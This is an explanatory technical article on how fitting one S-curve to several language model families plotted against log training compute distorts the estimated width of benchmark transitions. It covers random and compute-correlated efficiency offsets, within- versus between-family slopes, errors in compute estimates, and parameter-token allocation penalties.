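# Pooling language model families on one compute axis: effects on fitted benchmark transition widths

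## Compute, S-curves and the width of a transition

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. When researchers plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute, the amount of computation used in training, the points often follow an S-curve. Small models score no better than guessing, then accuracy climbs as compute increases and levels off near the maximum score. The transition width is the distance along the logarithmic compute axis over which the curve rises from 10% to 90% of its range.

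Most models on such a plot belong to a model family, a set of models in several sizes that one developer trains with nearly the same data and recipe, and a typical plot puts several families on one axis. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots eight tasks this way, using five families in total. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to about 2 × 10²² operations, while Google's LaMDA models did so up to about 10²³, five times as many. If a single curve is fitted to both sets of points, part of its width may come from the distance between the two families rather than from how fast either of them improves.

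### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer spends on training a model. Researchers usually estimate it from two numbers: N, the count of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D, the count of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The estimate is

C ≈ 6ND.

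*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. For each token, the network performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six. The count leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total compute in the models the paper analyses. The count also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. In Google's T5 only half of them are, so the paper uses a factor of 3 for that model.

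Meta's LLaMA-7B has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.0 × 10²² FLOP, or 22.6 on a log₁₀ axis. One unit on that axis is an order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten in compute.

Small errors in the compute estimate barely move a point on such an axis. If the true figure is 10% higher, the point moves by 0.04 OOM. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues list 1.34 trillion training tokens and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who trained the model, report 1.4 trillion tokens in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which gives 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP by 6ND. These two values are 0.02 OOM apart, while the gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA on the arithmetic problems was about 0.7 OOM.

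### The curve and its slope

On a multiple-choice benchmark a model that knows nothing still scores above zero, so the S-curve needs a floor. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the usual form, which in the notation used here is

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(α + βx), with x = log₁₀ C and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The floor γ is the accuracy of pure guessing, one divided by the number of answer options. It is 25% for MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects with four options per question. In the simpler version of their model, Maia Polo and colleagues fix γ at the guessing accuracy instead of estimating it, which leaves only α and β unknown. The slope β sets how steeply the curve rises, and α and β together set its midpoint, which lies at x = −α/β.

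To get the width, first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

p = (accuracy − γ) / (1 − γ).

Then take the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This transformation undoes the logistic function and turns the S-curve into a straight line, logit(p) = α + βx, whose slope β has the unit logits per OOM. At p = 0.9 the logit is ln 9, and at p = 0.1 it is −ln 9. The line therefore has to climb 2 ln 9, or about 4.39 logits, between the two points, and at β logits per OOM the climb takes

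width = 2 ln 9 / β ≈ 4.39 / β.

A slope of 1 gives a width of 4.4 OOMs, and a slope of 4 gives 1.1. Some papers use the natural logarithm of compute, and their slopes need multiplying by ln 10 (about 2.3) before they go into this formula. The width doesn't depend on the curve's position along the compute axis. The distance in OOMs between two families' curves on the same benchmark is their efficiency offset, which doesn't affect the width of a curve that describes only one family.

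For the LLaMA family, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists MMLU accuracies of 35.7% for LLaMA-7B and 63.9% for LLaMA-65B. With the floor at 25%, the rescaled scores are 0.14 and 0.52, and their logits are −1.79 and 0.08. The two models are 1.13 OOMs apart in compute, so the line between them has a slope of 1.65 logits per OOM. At that slope, the transition width, which on MMLU runs from 32.5% to 92.5% accuracy, is 2.7 OOMs. Nearly half of that accuracy range is above LLaMA-65B's score, so the fit there depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

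The fitted width depends on the floor, γ. If γ is zero, the same two accuracies give logits of −0.59 and 0.57, a slope of 1.02 and a width of 4.3 OOMs. The curve is flatter because accuracy from guessing now counts as partial progress.

### What the width is for

Forecasters care about the width because it converts into time. If training compute grows by g OOMs a year, a family that keeps its recipe takes width / g years to go from 10% to 90%. If compute quadruples every year, g is 0.60, so a width of 2.7 OOMs corresponds to about four and a half years and a width of 4.3 to about seven. The two widths give quite different estimates of how much warning there will be between the first signs of a skill and its near-mastery, although they differ here only because guessing was treated differently.

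The width also bears on a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, they say, performance stays near random up to a threshold of scale and then rises well above it. Ruan and colleagues answer that when only five models cover many orders of magnitude, a smooth but quickly rising S-curve can look like a jump. Using many more models, they found smooth S-curves on four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, although they plotted these against a score derived from other benchmarks, not against raw compute. On this view, transitions differ in how sudden they are, and the width is the natural measure of that difference.

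### The families and their sizes

The table below describes seven families that recur in this literature. The figures for GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM come from Wei and colleagues, and those for the other four come from Ruan and colleagues. Tokens per parameter are listed from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

| Family (developer) | Year | Sizes | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
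|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 8 | 125M–175B | 300B | 2,400 to 1.7 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ – 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | 4 | 417M–70B | 199B–1.34T | 750 to 19 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ – 5.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 3 | 8B–540B | 780B | 98 to 1.4 | 3.7 × 10²² – 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 2022 | 5 | 560M–176B | 341B–366B | 610 to 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²¹ – 3.9 × 10²³ |
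| LLaMA (Meta) | 2023 | 4 | 6.7B–65B | 1.0T–1.4T | 149 to 21 | 4.0 × 10²² – 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2023 | 8 | 70M–12B | 300B | 4,300 to 25 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ – 2.2 × 10²² |
| Qwen1.5 (Alibaba) | 2024 | 7 | 0.5B–72B | 2.4T–4.0T | 4,800 to 42 | 7.2 × 10²¹ – 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Within each of the GPT-3, PaLM and Pythia families, all models have the same training token count. Compute is therefore proportional to parameters, so a plot against log parameters has the same shape as a plot against log compute. BLOOM comes close to this pattern, with 341 billion tokens for the four smaller models and 366 billion for the largest. Meta used one trillion tokens for the two smaller LLaMA models and 1.4 trillion for the two larger ones. Qwen1.5 is less regular, with 2.4 trillion tokens for the three smallest models, 4 trillion for the next three and 3 trillion for the largest.

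Because the token count is fixed in GPT-3, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 2,400 to fewer than two as the models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter and stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. An increase of one OOM in compute therefore changes the models differently in each family. In GPT-3, the parameters grow tenfold with no more text, whereas between the two largest Chinchilla models both quantities rise together.

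### Why researchers pool families

Fitting a width to one family at a time is difficult because each family has few models. Ruan and colleagues note that developers of open models usually train only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions from scale. Their own collection has 77 base models from 21 families, an average of fewer than four each. Fitting a curve's position and slope takes at least two points, which leaves few to check the fit.

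LLaMA again shows how fragile the result is. Between the 7B and 13B models, the slope on MMLU is 3.3 logits per OOM, which implies a width of 1.3 OOMs. Between the 30B and 65B models, the slope is 0.97 and the width is 4.5 OOMs. The widths differ by a factor of more than three, even within one family and on one benchmark. A fit to all four models averages over this difference, but four points are too few to tell whether it reflects noise, the change in token count or a curve that is not logistic.

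More model sizes help measure a transition's width only if some of them fall within the transition. Pythia has eight sizes, but its three largest models score between 25.6% and 26.8% on MMLU, about what guessing gives, so the family provides almost no information about the transition on that benchmark. For Chinchilla, Wei and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model scores around chance on MMLU, and Hoffmann and colleagues report 67.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The two lie 1.8 OOMs apart with no model between them, so the family's data would look much the same whether the rise was gradual across that interval or very steep somewhere inside it.

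Pooling model families fills gaps in compute coverage. For example, all four LLaMA models fall between the two largest Chinchilla models in compute. The seven families together cover 4.3 orders of magnitude of compute, compared with 1.1 for LLaMA alone. On MMLU, the pooled plot has points near chance and many more points on the rising part of the curve than LLaMA alone. It still has no points near the top. The highest score that Ruan and colleagues list for any of these families is 77.2%, for Qwen1.5-72B, which is about 70% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

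David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) is the usual starting point for this approach. Ruan and colleagues describe it as fitting scaling curves, including S-shaped ones, to public models from different families, even though those families may differ in how efficiently they use compute. In the equation that Maia Polo and colleagues use to compare earlier work, α and β could in principle differ for every family. Owen's best-performing versions use one α and one β per benchmark for all families, with the floor either set to zero or replaced by a similar offset parameter. This is full pooling, where all families share one position and one slope. The alternatives are separate fits, where each family has its own position and slope, and a shared-slope fit, where only the position varies by family.

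Full pooling can predict the score of any model whose compute is known, even one from a developer with no earlier models to learn from. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore call Owen's approach more generalisable, though less accurate, because it doesn't use family information. But full pooling assumes that equal compute means equal expected accuracy. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, the largest BLOOM model used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 30.9% on MMLU, while LLaMA-30B used 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and scores 58.5%. A rising curve with the same position for every family must predict a slightly higher score for BLOOM than for LLaMA-30B, and so must treat LLaMA-30B's 28-point lead as scatter.

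## How differences between families flatten or steepen a pooled curve

Scatter like that between LLaMA-30B and BLOOM can also change the fitted width. For example, two families might have curves on some benchmark that are each 1 OOM wide, with midpoints 1 OOM apart and accuracy measured on the rescaled axis. Halfway between the midpoints, the more efficient family is at 90% and the other is at 10%, so their average is 50%. That average rises from 10% to 90% over 1.64 OOMs, compared with 1 OOM for each family alone.

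Pooling families can flatten the fitted curve, but it can also make the curve steeper than that of any family in the pool. The result depends on whether the more efficient families also have more compute, and on whether the researcher fits accuracies or their logits.

### Offsets unrelated to compute

To see how average accuracy varies with compute when families differ, suppose that every family's curve has the same width W and only the midpoints differ. The midpoints follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, in OOMs, and each family's midpoint is independent of how much compute its developer spent.

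The logistic curve has no simple formula for this average, but the cumulative normal curve, Φ, has one and is almost the same shape. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It passes 10% at z = −1.28 and 90% at z = 1.28, so it takes 2.56 standard deviations to go from one to the other. A normal curve with standard deviation t = W / 2.56 therefore has the same width as the logistic curve it replaces. For a family whose midpoint is m + u, accuracy at log compute x is

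p = Φ((x − m − u) / t).

This is the probability that a normal random variable with standard deviation t falls below x − m − u, which is the same as the probability that the variable plus u falls below x − m. Across families, u is also normal, with standard deviation s. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal and their variances add, so the average over all families is Φ((x − m) / √(t² + s²)). Its width is 2.56 · √(t² + s²), and putting W / 2.56 back in for t gives

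pooled width² ≈ W² + (2.56 s)².

With s = 0.5, about two-thirds of families lie within half an OOM of the average, or a factor of three in compute. Pooling then increases a true width of 1 to 1.6, but a true width of 3 only to 3.3. The approximate formula gives 1.63 and 3.26, close to the 1.64 and 3.28 obtained by numerically integrating the exact logistic curve. GPT-3 and LaMDA are 0.7 OOM apart on the arithmetic problems, so s = 0.35 for that pair, which would increase a width of 1 to 1.3.

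Because the two terms add as squares, pooling distorts sharp transitions most. Even if each family jumped from 10% to 90% at its own single point, the pooled curve would still be 2.56 s wide, or 1.3 OOMs at s = 0.5. Pooled plots are therefore least accurate for the transitions that people call sudden, which are the ones that matter to the argument about emergence.

A researcher who knows s can use the formula to calculate the true width from the pooled width, but for sharp transitions the result is sensitive to error in s. For a pooled width of 1.6, an s of 0.4 gives a true width of 1.2, while an s of 0.6 gives 0.4. For a pooled width of 3.3, the same values of s give 3.1 and 2.9.

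Statisticians know this effect from medical studies that follow many patients. Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, distinguish a subject-specific slope, which describes how one person's log-odds respond to a change, from a population-averaged slope, which describes how the average response changes. In a logistic model where people's baselines differ, the population-averaged slope is smaller by a factor of about √(1 + 0.346 v²), where v is the standard deviation of the baselines in logits. Here, families take the place of patients and v equals βs. The quadrature formula above gives the same expression with 0.340 in place of 0.346 because it matches the logistic and normal curves slightly differently.

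### Fitting accuracies or fitting logits

Pooling flattens the curve of average accuracy, and it flattens a fitted curve only if the fit follows that average. Least squares on accuracy does, because at any given level of compute the mean minimises the squared vertical distances to the points. Logistic regression, which maximises the likelihood of the right and wrong answers, also follows the average. Although its formula contains a logit, it still matches expected accuracy to the data.

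Suppose the researcher first converts each accuracy into a logit and then fits a straight line. For a model in a family with midpoint m + u,

logit(p) = β(x − m − u) = βx − βm − βu.

The last term is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to x, so it does not bias the estimated slope. The offsets now appear as vertical scatter around the line, with a standard deviation of βs. At s = 0.5, that is 2.2 logits for a transition 1 OOM wide and 0.73 logits for one 3 OOMs wide. If there is little other noise, dividing the scatter by the slope gives s. Two researchers with the same models and scores could therefore report widths of 1.6 and 1.0 OOMs only because they measured the errors on different scales.

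In a psychology example from the Psychonomic Society post *On being SMARTer than Vincent*, five participants' error curves rise at the same rate as problems get harder but start at different difficulties. Averaging the five error rates at each difficulty produces a much shallower curve. Averaging horizontally, by taking the mean difficulty at which participants reach each error rate (10%, 30% and so on), returns exactly the middle participant's curve. For parallel logistic curves, averaging the logits gives the same result. According to the post, horizontal averaging works only in fairly simple cases.

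On real benchmarks, the logit scale works poorly near chance. On MMLU, Pythia's three largest models score between 25.6% and 26.8%, which gives logits between −4.8 and −3.7. That difference of 1.2 percentage points could easily be noise, yet it changes the logit by 1.1, compared with 0.06 in the middle of the curve. A model that scores below 25% has no logit at all. Dropping such models biases the slope downwards, because the low-compute models that remain are the ones with favourable offsets or lucky scores. Replacing their scores with a small positive number makes the slope depend on the number chosen. An accuracy fit gives near-chance points no special influence, but it flattens the curve in a predictable way. A logit fit avoids that bias in principle but is sensitive to noise where many models score near chance.

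Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier when averaging learning curves. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* simulates 100 subjects over 120 trials. Each subject stays at chance until a moment of insight and then improves along a nearly straight line. The rates of improvement are similar, but the starting points vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 trials. The average curve suggests gradual learning from the first trial, although no subject learns that way. According to the chapter, Hayes found almost the same pattern in rats in 1953. Under a rule William Estes gave in 1956, averaging preserves a function's form if each parameter stands alone or multiplies a quantity that depends only on the horizontal variable. The line α + βx meets this condition, but the logistic curve does not, which is why averaging works on logits. *One Giant Leap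 for Categorizers* recounts Estes's warning that an average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. For instance, a pooled width of 1.6 could come from families with W = 1 and s = 0.5 or from families with W = 1.6 and no offsets.

### Offsets that change with compute

Efficiency is rarely unrelated to compute. Developers with more money may also have better data, and a family that appears two years after another may have both a larger budget and a better recipe. Let g now stand for the gain in efficiency, in OOMs, that goes with each extra OOM of compute across the models in the pool. (Earlier, g was the yearly growth of compute.) A model with one more OOM of compute then behaves as if it had 1 + g more. Its logit rises by β(1 + g), and the width becomes

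pooled width = W / (1 + g).

With g = 0.7, a true width of 3 shrinks to 1.8. With g = −0.3, meaning the smaller models in the pool are more efficient, it grows to 4.3. Unlike the flattening from random offsets, this change also affects fits on logits, because the offsets are now related to x. Wide and narrow transitions change by the same proportion.

The sign of g depends on which families are in the pool. It is positive when later families are both larger and better, but it can be negative when the pool combines large models from older families with small recent ones. Release dates alone don't determine the sign. Of the seven families described earlier, PaLM reaches the highest compute, while the newest, Qwen1.5, includes some much smaller models.

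Offsets can follow a trend and still vary around it. A fit on accuracy then has both distortions, and the width is

pooled width ≈ √(W² + (2.56 s)²) / (1 + g),

where s is now the scatter of the offsets around the trend. The table applies this to five true widths with s = 0.5.

| True width W | g = 0, logit fit | g = 0, accuracy fit | g = 0.7, logit fit | g = 0.7, accuracy fit | g = −0.3, logit fit | g = −0.3, accuracy fit |
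|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

At g = 0.7 and a true width of 1 OOM, the accuracy fit nearly recovers the true width, because the trend steepens the curve about as much as the scatter flattens it. In the same pool, a transition 0.5 OOMs wide looks too gradual and one 3 OOMs wide looks too sharp. Fitting the same models can therefore overestimate the width on one benchmark and underestimate it on another. Pooling also compresses differences between benchmarks, so the fitted widths of these two transitions differ by a factor of 2.4 instead of six.

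A steepened curve can still describe the pace of the field correctly, as long as compute and efficiency keep growing in the same proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute of new families grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and their efficiency by 0.42, which makes g equal to 0.7. At that rate of compute growth, a family with a fixed recipe would take five years to get through the transition on a benchmark with W = 3. The field as a whole, with improving recipes, would take 2.9 years, which is also the result of dividing the pooled width of 1.8 by 0.6. If compute growth fell to 0.3 OOMs a year and efficiency growth stayed the same, the transition would take 4.2 years, but using the pooled width would give 5.9.

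### The slope within families and the slope between them

The value of g depends partly on how the models are grouped, because efficiency differs from family to family and, in this simple picture, stays constant within each. An old decomposition makes the dependence explicit. *DIRECT* (2026), which analyses how the visual attributes of published content relate to audience response, states it for data that come from several sources and credits it to Mundlak's work of 1978. With families as the groups, and logits as the outcome, it reads

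b_pool = w_W · b_W + w_B · b_B.

The within-family slope, b_W, is the slope of a single line fitted to all the models after subtracting each family's mean log compute and mean logit from its models. The between-family slope, b_B, is the slope of a line fitted to the family means. The weights w_B and w_W are the shares of the variance in log compute that lie between and within families, so they add up to 1. The pooled slope is b_W + w_B · (b_B − b_W), which equals the within-family slope only if all families have the same mean log compute or b_B equals b_W.

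In an invented example of this weighting, three families have three models each, spaced 1 OOM apart. The first family covers 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP, the second 10²² to 10²⁴ and the third 10²³ to 10²⁵. Every family has a true width of 3 OOMs, so b_W is 1.46 logits per OOM, and each family is 0.7 OOMs more efficient than the one before. The family means are 1 OOM apart in compute, so b_B is 1.7 times b_W, or 2.49. Half of the variance in log compute lies between families, so w_B is 0.5, the pooled slope is 1.98 and the pooled width is 2.2 OOMs. The trend between families alone would give a width of 1.8 OOMs. In the previous formula, g is 0.35, the between-family trend of 0.7 multiplied by w_B.

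The pooled width depends on which models are included, even if each family's curve stays the same. If each family had five models instead of three, still 1 OOM apart and around the same means, the between-family share would fall to a quarter and the pooled width would be 2.6. If a researcher plotted only the largest model from each developer, as charts of leading models often do, there would be no within-family variance and the width would be 1.8. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026), a statistics paper, finds that the decomposition holds when the regression on group means weights each group by its number of observations. In a pooled fit, Pythia's mean gets twice the weight of LLaMA's because Pythia has eight models and LLaMA has four. A regression that weights families equally can produce a different b_B and won't, in general, reproduce the pooled slope.

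The two slopes can have opposite signs. Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, give the example of typing. A person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, but people who type fast on average are more experienced and make fewer. Among language models, the pooled slope would turn negative if g fell below −1, that is, if an extra OOM of compute went with a loss of more than one OOM in efficiency. Accuracy across the pool would then fall as compute rises, even though every family in it improved with scale.

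*DIRECT* argues that the pooled coefficient is correct for description, but that advice on what to change needs the within-source slope alone. For language models, the within-family slope predicts what a developer will gain from more compute under an unchanged recipe. The usual way to isolate this slope is to give every family its own intercept. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a law of this kind among its baselines, alongside Owen's fully pooled one.

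The fitted slope also depends on how the model treats the families' intercepts. Estimating each intercept freely has the same effect as subtracting family means. Treating them as random draws from a common distribution, as many multilevel models do, mixes some of the between-family slope back into the estimate. Hamaker and Grasman simulated 100 groups of 20 observations with a within-group slope of 0.3, a between-group slope of 1, and equal variance of the predictor within and between groups. Subtracting group means recovered 0.300. The model with random intercepts and no centring gave 0.323 in one set-up and 0.492 in another, where the between-group slope explained all the variation in the groups' intercepts and the individual observations were noisier. Ordinary pooling would have given about 0.65, so random intercepts removed most of the distortion in the first case and only about half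 of it in the second. The remaining distortion grows as groups shrink, since small groups provide less information about the within-group slope, and language model families usually have far fewer than 20 members.

When a pool has few families, chance can also distort the fitted width. Seven families will show some correlation between efficiency and compute even if the two are unrelated in general. With s = 0.5, a spread of 1 OOM in log compute across the pool, and half of the variance in log compute between families, the accidental value of g has a standard deviation of about 0.13. A true width of 3 would then be estimated as between 2.6 and 3.5 in about two-thirds of such pools, assuming a fit on logits and no other error. Adding more models from the same seven families wouldn't average this error out. Standard errors that treat each model as an independent observation don't include this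 error, because all the models in a family share one offset.

### Errors in the compute estimates

Errors in compute figures also shift points sideways, but unlike efficiency offsets, they produce a negative g by themselves. If a researcher overestimates a model's compute, its point moves to the right and the model looks inefficient. Overestimates are therefore overrepresented among the points furthest to the right, and underestimates among those furthest to the left. The errors flatten fits on both logits and accuracy.

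If V is the variance of true log compute among the models and e is the standard deviation of random, independent errors in the estimates, the slope shrinks by the factor

λ = V / (V + e²),

and the width becomes W / λ. In a pool where log compute has a standard deviation of 1 OOM, errors of 0.3 OOM, or a factor of two, turn a width of 3 into 3.3. On the accuracy scale, the same errors also blur the average curve, so the flattening there is somewhat larger.

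The same errors stretch the fitted width more within a single family, because its models span less compute. The four LLaMA models have a standard deviation in compute of about 0.45 OOM, so independent errors of a factor of two would stretch a width of 3 to about 4.3. Separate fits and shared-slope fits remove the offsets between families, but random errors in compute affect them more because they rely on this smaller within-family variance.

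Many errors are common to a whole family. If a developer misreports the number of training tokens and used the same number for every size, all of its models shift by the same distance on the log-compute axis. The within-family slope doesn't change, and the mistake acts like one more efficiency offset. For example, mistakenly using the factor of 6 for every T5 model, where Brown and colleagues use 3, would shift the entire family by 0.3 OOM. Errors that differ between models are more likely when a researcher has to guess each model's parameter or token count. Ruan and colleagues mention GPT-4 as a model whose developer has published no information on compute.

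### Families with different slopes

So far every family has had the same width, but widths may differ. Ruan and colleagues start from a compute law with a separate slope and intercept for each family on each benchmark. When the slopes differ, b_W is an average of them, with each family weighted by its number of models times the variance of their log compute. GPT-3, with eight models over 3.1 OOMs, would get more than eight times the weight of LLaMA, with four models over 1.1 OOMs, so a slope shared by these two families would depend mostly on GPT-3's slope.

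If the differences in slope are unrelated to compute, the average slope stays unbiased. In Hamaker and Grasman's simulations, the centred estimates stayed at about 0.3 when the within-group slope varied from group to group with a standard deviation of 0.1. However, because width is inversely proportional to slope, the width computed from an average slope is below the average width unless all the slopes are equal. For example, slopes of 1 and 4 correspond to widths of 4.4 and 1.1, which average 2.7, but their average slope of 2.5 corresponds to a width of 1.8.

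Averaging the accuracies of those two families gives a curve that isn't logistic. If both have the same midpoint, the average is steep in the middle, where the slope-4 family's accuracy rises most, and has long tails, where the slope-1 family's accuracy is still changing. The average takes 2.8 OOMs to rise from 10% to 90%, but a logistic curve with the same steepness at the midpoint takes only 1.8. The fitted width therefore depends on where the models fall along the transition, and a pool with few models near the top or bottom will make the transition look sharper than one that covers the whole range.

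Different slopes also mean that no single efficiency offset separates these two families. The steeper family needs 1.6 OOMs more compute than the other to reach 10% accuracy, the same amount to reach 50%, and 1.6 OOMs less to reach 90%.

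## Why equal compute does not buy equal accuracy

In the data of Ruan and colleagues, Alibaba's smallest Qwen1.5 model, with half a billion parameters and 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute, scores 39.4% on MMLU. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, used 54 times as much compute and scores 30.9%. The efficiency offset between the two is at least 1.7 orders of magnitude, and probably more, since BLOOM would need further compute to match Qwen1.5's score.

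On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the small Qwen model scores 49.1% and the same BLOOM model as above scores 76.4%. BLOOM's larger compute budget is only part of the reason, because the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM model used slightly less compute than the small Qwen model and still scores 54.4%. By interpolation between BLOOM sizes, the BLOOM family matches the Qwen model's score with about 0.3 OOM less compute. The sign of the efficiency offset between these two families therefore depends on the benchmark.

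### Splitting compute between parameters and tokens

A developer can spend the same compute on a large network that reads little text or on a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the effect of this choice on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token:

L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having only D tokens.

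Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original Chinchilla training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They found that the original constants fit these runs poorly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper printed rounded values. The original fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used about 20. The new fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, and implies about 20 tokens per parameter.

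With these constants, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters give a parameter term of 0.059 and its 300 billion tokens give a data term of 0.132, which together add 0.191 to the loss. For a fixed compute budget, the sum is smallest when a times the parameter term equals b times the data term. Since a and b are almost equal, the two terms should be too. A model with 41 billion parameters and 777 billion tokens has terms of 0.098 and 0.093, so it reaches GPT-3's predicted loss with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 3.15 × 10²³. GPT-3's allocation penalty is therefore 0.22 OOM.

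LLaMA-7B has the opposite imbalance. It was trained on too much text for its size, which gives it a penalty of 0.15 OOM. The table shows the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute needed with the best split (FLOP) | Penalty (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 125M | 2,400 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.75 |
| GPT-3 175B | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ | 0.22 |
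| BLOOM 176B | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-7B | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-65B | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 0.00 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 4,800 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 7.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.99 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 42 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.03 |

Allocation can't explain why Qwen1.5-0.5B beats BLOOM on MMLU. The small Qwen model has by far the largest allocation penalty in the table, so correcting for allocation strengthens the contrast. With the best split, reaching BLOOM's predicted loss would take about 350 times as much compute as reaching the Qwen model's, so other factors must account for at least 2.5 orders of magnitude. On HellaSwag, allocation may well explain why the small Qwen model scores below BLOOM models of similar compute.

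The penalty also changes within a family, so a family's own width depends partly on how its developer set the token counts. In Qwen1.5, the penalty falls from 0.99 OOM for the smallest model to 0.03 OOM for the largest. Those two models are 2.3 OOMs of compute apart, which is equivalent to 3.2 OOMs of well-allocated compute. If accuracy follows loss, the family's transitions therefore look about 30% narrower than those of a family that keeps the ratio near 20. For GPT-3, the same calculation gives about 15%.

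These penalties are approximate. The original runs covered models of up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. GPT-3 has more parameters than that, and Qwen1.5 was trained on more tokens. With the unrounded original constants, the penalty would be 0.38 OOM for GPT-3 and 0.05 for LLaMA-7B, although the gap between Qwen1.5-0.5B and BLOOM would still widen. The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance held. The best ratio may still vary with the training text, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality data favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

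### Data and training recipe

Comparing CodeLlama-7B with Llama-2-7B comes close to a controlled experiment on training data. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B on another half a trillion tokens, mostly computer code, so the two models share an architecture and their first two trillion tokens. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the extra training raises the score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, from 12.8% to 33.5% and lowers the MMLU score from 43.8% to 31.1%.

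These changes can be converted into compute using Llama-2's own curve. Its 7B and 70B models are exactly 1 OOM apart in compute, and the MMLU slope between them is 1.49 logits per OOM. At that slope, CodeLlama-7B needs about 1 OOM more compute than Llama-2 to reach the same MMLU score, counting the compute used to train it on code. On HumanEval, it outscores Llama-2-70B with 0.9 OOM less compute, so its offset there is at least 0.9 OOM in the other direction. Both offsets came from changing the last fifth of the training text.

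CodeLlama is an extreme case. Public models are less informative about ordinary choices of data because, as *DataDecide* (2025) points out, they differ in data, optimiser and modelling decisions all at once. *DataDecide* therefore trained its own models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested them on ten tasks. Some collections are well-known web corpora such as C4 and FineWeb, while others vary the filtering, the removal of duplicates or the mixture of sources. This design separates the effect of data from that of the rest of the recipe, but it covers only low compute. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Pythia-12B, with 36 times that compute, still scores near chance on MMLU.

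In the observational study *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues described 92 open base models, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, by their architecture and by the share of code, web pages, books and other sources in their training text. They trained tree-based regression models to predict benchmark scores, once from parameter count and number of training tokens alone and once with these design features added. Adding the features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by about 3% to 28%. On MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, the error fell from 3.97 to 3.54 percentage points. Always guessing the median score gave an error of 12.25 points.

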